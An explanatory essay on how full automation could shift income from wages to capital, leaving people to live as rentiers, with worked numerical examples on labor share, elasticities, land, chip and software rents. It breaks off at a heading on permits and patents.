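# Humanity as a rentier class in an economy run by AI

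## What it would mean for humanity to live on capital income

Most people today get most of their income by selling their labor. Economists and AI researchers have described a future of full automation, in which machines can do every productive task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, so almost nobody lives by selling labor. People would still have an income if they owned the machines, the land beneath them, or shares in the companies that run them. They would then be rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work. The idea that humanity as a whole might become a rentier class appears in the literature both as a reassurance and as a warning.

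A family of four in such an economy might receive $80,000 a year even though neither parent has a job and no employer would hire either of them at a wage they could live on. Their shares, worth $600,000, pay $30,000 in dividends, the part of a company's profit that it pays out to its owners. Government bonds worth $200,000 yield $8,000 in interest, and a small flat that they let to tenants brings in $12,000 after repairs. The remaining $30,000 is a public payment of $7,500 per person, which the government funds from its own shares or from a tax on company profits. All of these payments ultimately depend on productive property, including the rent, which the tenants pay out of their own dividends.

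Day to day, this family lives much as a comfortable retired couple does now. The inequality economist Branko Milanovic (2025) would argue that it is better off than a working family with the same income, because earning a hundred dollars in wages takes effort and leaves the worker tired, while collecting a hundred dollars in interest takes only a trip to the bank. But workers who walk out deprive their employer of labor, whereas if this family sells its shares, the machines keep running for the buyer.

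The economist Robin Hanson has imagined people as retirees, living on their investments in an economy of brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains that think and work as the originals would). Another argument is that the division of property at the time of automation might last for a very long time, because whoever builds a machine can own it and whatever it goes on to make, whereas nobody can own the next generation of workers. The landed aristocracy is evidence against this, since it entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but still lost its lead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell worries mainly about inequality among people, and expects nearly everything to end up with the wealthiest and their heirs unless states tax capital heavily. Barnett, Besiroglu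 and Erdil (2025) are the most optimistic. In *Life after work*, they expect wages to collapse and most people to end up far richer. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Their real-world comparison is Qatar. By their figures, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce there, and the citizens, the other 6%, have most state benefits to themselves, including a minimum pension above $5,700 a month and early retirement at 50. Qatar fairly illustrates how a small group can live well on an economy in which others do the work, but it is weaker as a forecast. Its money comes largely from natural gas, which competitors cannot manufacture, and Qataris run the state that distributes it. Whether people would have either advantage in an economy run by AI is in dispute.

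### A small economy in numbers

A hypothetical town of 100 people produces $10 million worth of goods and services a year, after covering the replacement of worn-out equipment. It uses labor and capital, where capital means everything productive that someone can own other than human labor, such as machines, chips, buildings, software, and land. The town's capital is worth $60 million, of which $50 million is machines and buildings and $10 million is land. Workers receive $7 million of the year's output in wages, and the owners of capital receive the other $3 million.

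The labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, is therefore 70%, and the capital share is 30%, which is within the historical range of 20 to 40% that Trammell gives for developed countries. The return on capital, usually written *r*, is the yearly income from capital as a percentage of its value. Here it is $3 million on $60 million, or 5%. A resident with an average holding of $600,000 gets $30,000 a year from it, on top of any wages.

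Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring an asset into use. Nobody would build machines that earned nothing, so the 5% return on machines is roughly what it takes to get them built. The land would be there whatever it earned, so all of its $500,000 a year is economic rent. A tenant's monthly payment is only partly economic rent, because it pays for the building as well as the land. In the town, land brings in 5% of all income, which is about the share Trammell reports for natural resources worldwide.

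Machines can also earn economic rent while they are scarce. Suppose a firm holds the only license to a chip design and earns 15% on chips it would have been willing to make for 5%. The extra ten points are economic rent, and they last until a competitor makes something as good. Rentiers have reason to care whether they own machines or land, because anyone with enough money can build another data center and drive down the earnings of existing ones, while the supply of land in the middle of town is fixed.

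### The income identity

Now automate the town. Machines do every task, wages fall to almost nothing, and whatever people receive they receive as owners. Then:

**human income = human share of capital × return on capital × capital stock**

The human share is the fraction of capital that belongs to people rather than to AI systems or emulations that hold property. The equation is an accounting relationship, not a forecast. It holds whenever wages are zero and people's capital earns the same average return as everyone else's. The second condition could easily fail, for instance if people mostly owned old houses while other owners held the chip factories.

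*Capitalization of the World* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026), a study of household surveys from dozens of countries, also expresses capital income as the return times the capital stock. It finds that property income per person grew by 3.2% a year between 2000 and 2020, against 1.2% for output per person, and it treats the 3.2% as the return itself. Treating the growth rate as the return works only if owners reinvest everything they earn. If people live on their capital income and spend all of it, their capital stock does not grow.

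The three terms on the right of the identity can move in opposite directions. In the table, the automated town produces ten times as much as before, and the last two columns differ only in how much of the capital people own.

| | Before automation | Automated, people own 40% | Automated, people own 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | $60 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Return on capital | 5% | 10% | 10% |
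| Wages | $7 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total income | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Human income | $10 million | $40 million | $5 million |
| Human income per person | $100,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Human share of total income | 100% | 40% | 5% |

In the middle column, people have lost more than half of the economy but have four times their original income. In the last column, they have half their original income, although the economy is just as productive. The break-even point is a human share of 10%, because total income has grown tenfold. In general, human income rises as long as total income grows by a larger factor than the human share shrinks. If the capital stock grows by 10% a year at a steady return and the human share falls by 3% a year, human income still grows by about 6.7% a year.

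These are averages, and a single resident could own the entire 40%. The public payment would spread income more widely, but its effect on total human income depends on whom the government taxes. Taxing capital that people own only redistributes income among them, while taxing capital that AI systems own raises the human total, just as a larger human ownership share would. If people owned 40% of the capital and the government taxed the income from the rest at 25% to fund the payment, people would receive 55% of all income.

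Barnett and colleagues rely a good deal on payments of this kind. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay out more than $150,000 per adult per year on average. This result depends heavily on tax revenue keeping pace with output, but the United States finances its public pensions mainly from a tax on wages, which full automation would remove. Governments would have to collect the money from capital instead, and Trammell observes that they already tax capital income at significantly lower rates than labor income, probably because investors can easily move new investment abroad.

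### Five conditions

For the family of four to go on living as it does, five things have to be true at once.

1. **Capital earns.** The machines, land and licenses bring in more than they cost to run and replace, and the particular assets that people hold are among those that do.
2. **People own it.** Some of the capital belongs to human beings, whether directly, through a pension fund or through a state that pays them from it.
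3. **The income reaches them.** Managers, trustees and tax offices stand between a machine's earnings and the family's bank account, and any of them could keep the money or spend it on something else.
4. **Others respect the ownership.** A share is a claim, worth only as much as courts and police, or whoever commands the means of force, are willing to enforce.
5. **The income buys what they need.** The family does well on $80,000 if food and housing are cheap, and badly if richer buyers have bid up the price of land and energy.

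The first two conditions correspond to the terms of the identity. The other three determine whether income on paper becomes money people can spend, and a high return does not make up for the lack of any of them. For example, a household with a large portfolio has no secure income if no court will hear its case.

### The starting point in 2026

Few households could live on capital income now. Liu (2026), in *Net Worth Percentile Table by Age and Income (2026)*, a private tabulation of the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances, puts the median American household's net worth at $216,100 and the threshold for the top tenth at about $2.54 million. At a return of 4%, an income of $50,000 requires $1.25 million. On paper, more than a tenth of households have that much, but fewer than half do. Even this overstates how many could live on capital, since net worth includes the family home,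 which gives its occupants no cash income. Households headed by someone aged 75 or over are the richest age group, with a median net worth of $504,000 according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*, and 4% of that is about $20,000, less than a third of the group's median income of $67,000. The figures for cash actually received are much lower. In American data for 2022, Milanovic finds that 59% of households got less than $100 per person a year from capital. In the countries that Milanovic and Ranaldi cover, 73% of people had no capital income or almost none in 2020, and someone at the 99th percentile received about $16,300, which would be little to live on in a rich country. Surveys miss many of the very rich, but that hardly changes the results for everyone else.

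Workers still receive more than half of output. The American labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary and covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy. Some of the other 47% covers worn-out equipment and taxes on production, so not all of it is income for rentiers. The available numbers on how much work AI does are only proxies. One in four American workers used generative AI on the job in a Federal Reserve survey of October 2025, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but that figure doesn't measure how much work was done with it. Goldman Sachs analysts think that AI could affect a quarter of all work hours, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, but that is an estimate of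 potential. (The 52.8% in the headline is a second-quarter figure from before the Bureau's latest revision.) Human work hours have not begun to shrink. In the third quarter, Americans in nonfarm business worked 0.2% more hours than a year earlier.

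## How full automation would shift income from wages to capital

Over the past two centuries, investors have built up an enormous stock of machines and buildings, and wages have risen along with it because machines needed people to run them. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns less for its owner, while a carpenter with good tools produces more and can ask for higher pay. Labor and capital were gross complements, meaning that when capital became more plentiful, its share of income tended to fall. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to people who own the few oases in a desert. Each profits by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total, and everyone who drinks it gains.

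Trammell and Patel dispute the view of the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that capital has substituted easily for labor for centuries, so that saving by the rich has always widened inequality. Several facts count against this view. The capital share stayed within a fairly narrow range for a very long time. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which makes sense only if labor is the scarce input. Rich economies have also grown at a steady pace, but if machines could multiply without workers, growth would speed up with every improvement in the machines. Piketty's evidence is that capital's share dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel suggest several other explanations for the dip, including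 heavy regulation of capital.

The most direct evidence comes from estimates of the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Capital and labor are gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviews 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. It finds no agreement on the exact value, mainly because researchers model technological change differently, but Trammell and Patel cite it as showing that low substitutability is a very robust result for the United States. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, reviews 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after correcting for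 publication bias and two problems of method. All these estimates are based on machines that needed operators, so they provide little evidence about machines that don't.

### The production function

Economists usually express the relationship with a constant-elasticity production function:

**Y = A (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A is the level of technology. The parameter α sets the weight of capital, and ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If markets are competitive, so that a machine or a worker earns what it adds to output, then:

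**capital share = αK^ρ / (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)**

The ratio of capital income to wages is therefore proportional to (K/L)^ρ. Suppose capital starts with one third of all income, half as much as wages, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the capital share falls to about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, reaching about 1.58, and the capital share rises to about 61%.

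| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wage per worker | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.4 |

In the top row, the owners of capital have ten times as many machines but a fifth of their former income, like the well-diggers. Wages rise in every row, even the last, where labor's share falls from 67% to 39%, so a falling labor share doesn't imply falling wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline of the American labor share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut labor's share of it. They expect the opposite effect when the labor share falls because firms have gained market power.

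Their estimate of the American elasticity is 0.92. At that elasticity, accumulating capital should have raised the labor share slightly, but the share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Something other than accumulation pushed it down, and the leading explanations are automation, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and an aging population. The function above can describe automation only as a change in the parameters α or σ, and full automation would change them drastically.

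### When machines build machines

As the elasticity rises toward infinity, ρ approaches 1 and the production function turns into a simple sum. An extra machine then adds the same amount of output however few workers there are. If machines also do all the work of building more machines, labor can drop out altogether, which leaves:

**Y = A × K, and r = A − depreciation**

If A, the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, is 25 cents, and machines lose 10% of their value a year, the return is 15%. Owners who put four fifths of their output into new machines would increase their capital by 10% a year (0.8 × 25% minus 10%). The return stays at 15% as their capital grows, because no shortage of workers lowers it.

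Now suppose that the workers in the town of 100 people keep earning $7 million a year while capital income grows by 10% a year from $3 million. After 50 years, capital income is about $350 million, and the labor share has fallen from 70% to 2%, even though no one's pay has been cut. In most models the labor share tends to zero in this way, because income from machines keeps growing while income from work doesn't.

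### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Real economies have thousands of occupations, and machines won't master them all at once. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, shows that such an economy reaches nearly the same outcome. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind takes a certain amount of compute (computing resources) to replicate. For physical work, compute stands for a bundle of inputs that includes the energy to run machines. He assumes that every kind of work eventually becomes replicable with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

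He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so its value rises without bound if its quantity stays fixed while the economy expands. Producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottleneck work. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth, and his examples include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics.

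Restrepo proves that the economy ends up automating all bottleneck work, so work can stay exclusively human only if the economy can grow without more of it. This is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialize in whatever they are relatively best at and leave the rest to machines. Suppose that only people produced electricity while computers multiplied everything else. The fixed number of human hours would limit growth, and electricity would become more and more expensive until it became profitable to divert compute to producing it.

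After that point, people and compute add to total output separately instead of multiplying each other's output, whatever the production function looked like before. A worker earns the value of the compute that she saves. If replicating her job would take compute that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods a year, she earns $60,000, whether the economy has doubled in size or grown a thousandfold. The same limit applies to supplementary work. A potter keeps his job only as long as he costs less than the compute that would replace him.

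The labor share therefore can't exceed human workers' share of total compute, counting workers as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo puts a brain at roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, all of today's computers at 10^21, and the long-run potential at 10^54. On these figures, eight billion brains have at least thousands of times the computing power of the world's computers, and compute would have to grow between a millionfold and a billionfold before the limit fell to 1%. Compute grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, so at that pace this would take about 50 to 80 years. The labor share could fall sooner, because many jobs may take far less compute than a whole brain.

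Restrepo argues that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in an efficient market. But he compares full automation with an economy that has no AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that workers today already live with partial automation, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from further automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert part of a job. Restrepo also finds that total wages rise smoothly if compute is the limiting factor, but that if software breakthroughs set the pace, a profession's pay drops suddenly when machines become able to do its last remaining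 task.

*We Won't be Missed* ends with the thought that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in Restrepo's economy hardly anyone would notice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes this because someone has to check what the machines produce. It argues that the cost of human verification is the real limit on growth, and that accumulating unchecked machine work would fill the economy with worthless output. But checking is also work, which Restrepo assumes machines can eventually replicate like any other, so the objection is to his premise rather than his reasoning. It would hold for as long as machines could not reliably check one another.

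### How wages could fall below subsistence

The argument about the zone without AI fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote *Life after work*, starts from this weakness in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI. He begins with a standard production function, in which output is A × L^a × K^b, and counts AI workers as labor because he assumes they can do everything people do.

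Suppose labor's exponent, a, is 2/3 and capital's, b, is 1/3. If AI multiplies the labor supply by a thousand while the stock of factories and roads stays the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its original level. Barnett thinks physical capital could well be the bottleneck for a while, but AI can build factories too, and if capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage returns to where it started. Nobody can make more land, however. If land has an exponent of 0.1, labor 0.6 and capital 0.3, then multiplying everything except land by a thousand cuts the wage in half, and the wage keeps falling as labor and capital grow further.

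Better technology could offset this, so Barnett thinks it plausible that wages will hold up or rise for many years. He doubts that it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, wages drift toward the cost of sustaining the cheapest worker. In a purely human economy that cost is subsistence, because when wages drop below it, people starve and labor becomes scarce again. With AI workers, the lower limit is the cost of powering a machine, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Demand from the same machines would also raise the price of farmland.

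He puts the chance that wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses rather than results from the model, and they depend on AI being a full substitute for labor, on at least one essential input being fixed in supply, and on innovation eventually running into physical limits. Comparative advantage would not keep wages above subsistence, because it guarantees only that people gain something from trade, even if their best work is worth just ten cents an hour.

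A fixed factor may hurt wages even if automation is never complete. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain. Without a fixed factor, wages can keep growing if enough tasks are left to people. With a fixed factor weighted at 10% in production, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years.

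Restrepo answers that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labor. This is reassuring for people as a whole, since they own the land, but a worker who rents her home could lose as much as her landlord gains.

### Whether the labor share reaches zero

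The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but denies that the share must reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he calls an economy with no labor income a knife-edge case that can come about in only two ways. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, which requires an infinite elasticity of substitution and not just a high one, or capital grows without end while labor keeps some value.

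He thinks endless growth is unlikely because people stop adding capital once the return no longer covers both depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because the rapid progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also produces better chips the next year. With 3% for waiting, machines would have to yield 33% a year, however large the capital stock became. If the return ever fell below that level, accumulation would stop, and the capital share might settle at 60, 70 or 80%.

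Depreciation may slow the growth of the stock of machines less than this suggests. Most of the 30% is a fall in price, and the machines themselves still work. If next year's chip does the same job for 25% less money, owners of this year's chip take a loss, but the same savings will buy a third more chips.

Albrecht's point about infinite elasticity also loses some of its force in Restrepo's model, which derives it instead of assuming it. Once machines can do all bottleneck work at a finite cost, they become perfect substitutes at the margin, and an economy with any number of occupations behaves like the simple sum. But Restrepo does assume that compute grows without limit, and Albrecht's doubts about that apply in full. Thompson and colleagues share them. Improvements in chips have slowed, and if the cost of automating the remaining tasks falls too slowly, investment could stop while compute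 is still finite. Labor would then keep a positive share of income, and the size of that share would depend on how much compute had grown.

Albrecht reports that the AI policy researcher Séb Krier reaches basically the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, Krier also cautions that predictions of this sort rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. He finds them useful for widening the range of options but rarely a sufficient basis for acting now. That caution is fair for any claim about the exact endpoint, but Albrecht considers a capital share of 80% possible, which would be twice the top of the historical range.

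### Goods that only people can make

Labor could also keep a large share of income if customers insist on human workers. Thompson and colleagues argue that a faster machine is no substitute for an athlete because human struggle makes a race worth watching. Carers and therapists might be similarly hard to replace. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. This argument is persuasive for diagnosis and treatment, but less so for keeping a patient company.

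Even a mild preference of this kind could have large effects, as Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) before he argues against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human-made goods at most one. Each good's price is proportional to the satisfaction added by the last unit consumed. With one unit of each, labor receives 9% of spending. If human-made goods stay at one unit, labor's share rises to about half with five units of machine-made goods and to 99% with ten. This happens because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while human hours remain limited.

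Machines could multiply without any human help while their owners spent most of their income on concerts. Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything the economy produces as a single output, so a shortage of labor would slow the building of machines as well. Patel has remarked that sports and restaurants would hardly be a bottleneck for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would capture the energy of a whole star. That could be true even if most spending went to such services.

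Trammell thinks that human-made goods will slow the fall of the labor share but probably not stop it. Other things would also stay scarce or keep their value. Natural beaches are limited, rival armies can absorb any amount of equipment, and some people would pay almost without limit for more years of life. If spending on any one of these grows faster than spending on labor, the labor share still falls toward zero. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of output, and its wages make up less than 0.6% of output.

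Consuming human-made goods also takes time, which stays scarce however rich people are. Most people wouldn't go back to riding horses even if the ride were free, because it is slow and bumpy, and many already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at a human performance means giving up something better, so the performance can lose value even if the number of performers doesn't grow. Trammell expects machine-made experiences to improve at least as much as human ones.

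His other main reply is that machine-made goods are not all alike. The original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because competitors kept inventing new drinks, although none could sell the same one. Likewise, Mongolians came to buy cars and telephones, though an economist there in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts and end up spending nearly everything on singers. AI could keep inventing new goods that people want, which would keep machine output from losing its value.

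These analogies show that people often find substitutes for a scarce product, but a friend or a favorite athlete is harder to replace than a soda. The Forethought essay cites better evidence from a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and that machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both trends should have raised the labor share, but it fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. Still, Hubmer's data come from an economy in which people bought most labor because they needed the work done. How much they would pay for human involvement alone is mostly unknown. Trammell grants that it may be a lot, since people already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch much stronger programs.

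### If labor kept 20%

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes one way labor could keep a fixed share of income. In its model, machines take over all cognitive work but never manage some essential physical task. If physical work has a weight of 20% and the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is exactly one, labor receives 20% of income however much compute there is. The share stays fixed only at that exact elasticity. As compute grows, labor's share tends to zero if the elasticity is above one and to 100% if it is below one.

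The difference it would make to people is large. If automation again raises the income of the town of 100 people from $10 million to $100 million, they receive:

| Labor share | People own 40% of the capital | People own 5% of the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million | $5 million |
| 5% | $43 million | $9.75 million |
| 20% | $52 million | $24 million |

With a labor share of 20%, even people who own only 5% of the capital have more than twice what they started with, because wages alone have risen from $7 million to $20 million. The total of $100 million may be too high here, since work that machines can't do also slows growth. If the 20% comes from an essential physical task, for example, ten times as much compute yields only about 6.3 times as much output, and people would have about $15 million, which is still more than they started with.

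The bottom row still resembles the rentier scenario in many ways. Four fifths of all income goes to the owners of capital, so who is rich depends more on who owns the machines than on anything else. But people no longer depend entirely on property. As long as labor's share stays constant, wages grow as fast as the economy, and a person who owns no capital can get richer by working.

The labor share may be hard to keep constant, though. Trammell and Patel observe that if wages keep rising with output, so does the reward for building a machine that does the remaining work. A stable 20% share would have to come mostly from customers who want a human and would refuse a perfect copy. Pay for such work might be very unequal. If most of it went to a few famous performers, a typical family would need income from capital almost as badly as if the labor share had fallen to zero.

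## Which assets would still earn an income

Rentiers could disappear from a rich economy if capital became so plentiful that its owners could charge almost nothing for it. Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), called this the "euthanasia of the rentier" and thought it achievable within one or two generations. He argued that an owner of capital can charge interest only because capital is scarce, just as a landowner can charge rent because land is. Nature may limit the supply of land, but people can keep building machines until the last one earns little more than its replacement cost, plus a margin for risk and for the skill of running it. The "functionless investor", who contributes only ownership, would then receive nothing.

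Keynes predicted ninety years ago that capital would become so abundant that owning it would earn almost nothing. It still earns a return, perhaps because new technology has kept creating uses for it. Full automation would create many more uses but also far more capital, so whether Keynes was wrong or just early depends on what other inputs the machines need.

### When the return on capital falls

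Keynes's argument works when some other input stays scarce. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, that input was labor. Ten times as much capital earned a fifth of its former income in total, so a machine that used to bring in $50 a year brought in $1. Under full automation, a shortage of workers no longer pushes the return down.

A shortage of land could drive down the return on machines. Suppose that machines have an exponent of 0.9 in production and land has 0.1, and that machines return 25% a year before depreciation and 15% after it. With ten times as many machines on the same land, the return after depreciation falls to about 10%. With a thousand times as many it falls to 2.5%, and at about 9,500 times it reaches zero. With a thousand times as many machines, their owners would still earn about 170 times their original income, while landowners would earn about 500 times theirs.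 New technology would postpone the fall in returns by getting more output from the same land.

Well before land runs short, competition would eliminate the economic rent on most machines and leave a normal return, just enough to persuade someone to build and keep them. Keynes thought that interest rewarded "no genuine sacrifice", so abundant capital could remove nearly all of it. Albrecht's savers, who want 3 to 5% for waiting, would stop investing before returns fell that far. Keynes considered this too and answered that the state could go on saving in their place. A normal return is therefore safe only as long as nobody with enough money will invest for less.

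Bayraktar (2026) separates the normal return on capital from economic rent in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*. In his model, households earn the return on productive capital plus their share of the profits firms make by replacing paid workers. If $100 million of capital returns 5% and these extra profits come to $8 million, households earn 13% when they own all the claims on the profits and 7% when they own a quarter. He also assumes that adopting AI makes older equipment obsolete, so depreciation rises from 6% a year to 18.5% when his index of automation reaches one half. A machine that yields 20% before depreciation then returns 1.5% instead of 14%. Bayraktar chose the higher depreciation rate for a pessimistic scenario and did not estimate it, but faster obsolescence would lower the return for anyone whose savings are in old machines.

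### Chips, robots and software

An economy run by AI needs machines to act and something to direct them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build a model on this division. Physical capital, K, includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary equipment. Cognition, S, can come from people, H, or from AI software, AI:

**Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)**

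**S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)**

The parameter θ is below zero, which makes hardware and cognition gross complements: a robot and its instructions are each useless without the other. Under full automation ω is above zero, so AI can replace people in every essential task. Hardware's income relative to cognition's is proportional to (K/S)^θ, where K is hardware and S is cognition. Because θ is negative, hardware's share rises as cognition becomes more plentiful.

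Suppose that hardware starts with 40% of income, θ is −1 and ω is 1. If the hardware and the number of people stay the same while AI adds more and more cognition, income divides as follows:

| Total cognition | Hardware | People | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| × 3 | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| × 10 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| × 100 | 98.5% | under 0.1% | 1.5% |

Software owners earn high incomes while software is replacing human workers. Once there is more cognition than there are machines for it to direct, the income shifts to the machines' owners. Growiec and colleagues expect software's share to tend to zero even if AI remains a tool or automates only some essential tasks, though in those cases human work is the bottleneck and people keep a large share. Research cited by Trammell provides some historical support, showing that most of the profit from a new technology goes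 to the owners of whatever complements it. Railroads, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods on them more than the people who built them. Developers of new technology still tend to capture more than an average firm does.

The limit holds only if cognition outgrows hardware forever. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the shares would settle and software would keep some income. Their economic model also barely covers market power. Copying an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) onto another chip costs almost nothing, so competition among similar models would drive the price of using them down toward the cost of the hardware. But a company with the only model good enough to run everyone's robots could demand a large part of what the robots earn. That income would last as long as the company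 kept the weights secret or stayed ahead of its rivals.

Hardware owners could together receive nearly 100% of income without chips being a good investment. If factories can expand freely, each dollar invested in hardware earns only a normal return. Chips and data centers earn economic rent, a return above the normal one, only until factories catch up with demand. Robots would probably lose that rent faster once they can build more robots.

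Even a permanent limit on the number of chips might not protect their owners' income. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) simulates two invented economies. In the first, the stock of computing hardware is fixed, but technology keeps getting more out of it and people want only a fixed amount of what it produces. The hardware's rent falls from 64 units to almost nothing. In the second, a hard limit on total computing output remains binding however much technology improves, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. Song used AI tools extensively and says the proofs still need a final manual check, but the underlying point is sensible: scarce chips earn a lasting rent only if people keep wanting more computing than all the chips can supply. Predicting that the hardware share will tend to one means assuming that this demand continues.

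### Land, energy and minerals

Growiec and colleagues leave land and energy out of their production function, but on current figures this omission makes little difference. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of world income, and about 3% in recent data. They count fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not the land under cities. The share has shown no trend for half a century, even though labor and capital grew much faster than the use of natural resources. If resources were very hard to replace, their share should have risen. Eden and Kuruc therefore infer an elasticity of substitution close to one between resources and everything else.

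With enough growth, even a small difference between the elasticity of substitution and one has a large effect on resources' share of income. Suppose that resources start at 3% of income and everything else then grows a thousandfold relative to them. With an elasticity of exactly one, their share stays at 3%. It rises to about 6% with an elasticity of 0.9, to 49% with two thirds, and to 97% with one half. Eden and Kuruc studied how a somewhat larger or smaller human population would affect incomes. Their data suit that question well but are much weaker evidence about a thousandfold expansion of machines.

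Trammell expects land's share of income to stay low for a long time and then climb, presumably toward 100%, as solar panels and robot factories fill the available land. An investor who buys cheap land now may be right that the share will rise and still wait most of a lifetime for the income. City land already earns more than you would expect from the 5% share, because people pay to be near one another. Robot factories have less reason to crowd together, so downtown land could lose part of its advantage as remote land gains some.

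Energy is partly a natural resource and partly a manufactured product. Anyone with money can build another solar panel, so panels should earn a normal return. Sunny sites and oil fields are in fixed supply, so their owners can collect rent. According to Trammell, American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states for the oil, not the local labor. A connection to a crowded power grid can also earn rent, but only until someone builds more lines.

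Owning ore in the ground and waiting for its price to rise is less safe than standard theory suggests. Standard economics predicts that the price of a non-renewable resource will rise at the rate of interest, because if it rose more slowly, a mine owner would do better to dig everything up and invest the proceeds. The price should then double about every 14 years at an interest rate of 5%, and about every five years at 15%. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019) describe this prediction in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change, and Endogenous Growth* and point out that long-run price trends have not followed it.

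Automation also need not raise the rent of fixed assets. In Song's model, the rent rises only if people's demand for automated goods grows slowly enough, as prices fall, that they end up spending less of their resources on them. Suppose people have resources worth 100 and spend 40 of them on automated goods. If those goods become ten times cheaper and people buy five times as many, spending on them falls to 20. People then have more money to bid for land, and land rents rise by a third. If people instead buy twenty times as many, spending rises to 80 and land rents fall by two thirds. The exact numbers depend on Song's assumption that people always divide the remaining money between land and other things in the same proportions.

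### Permits, licenses and patents

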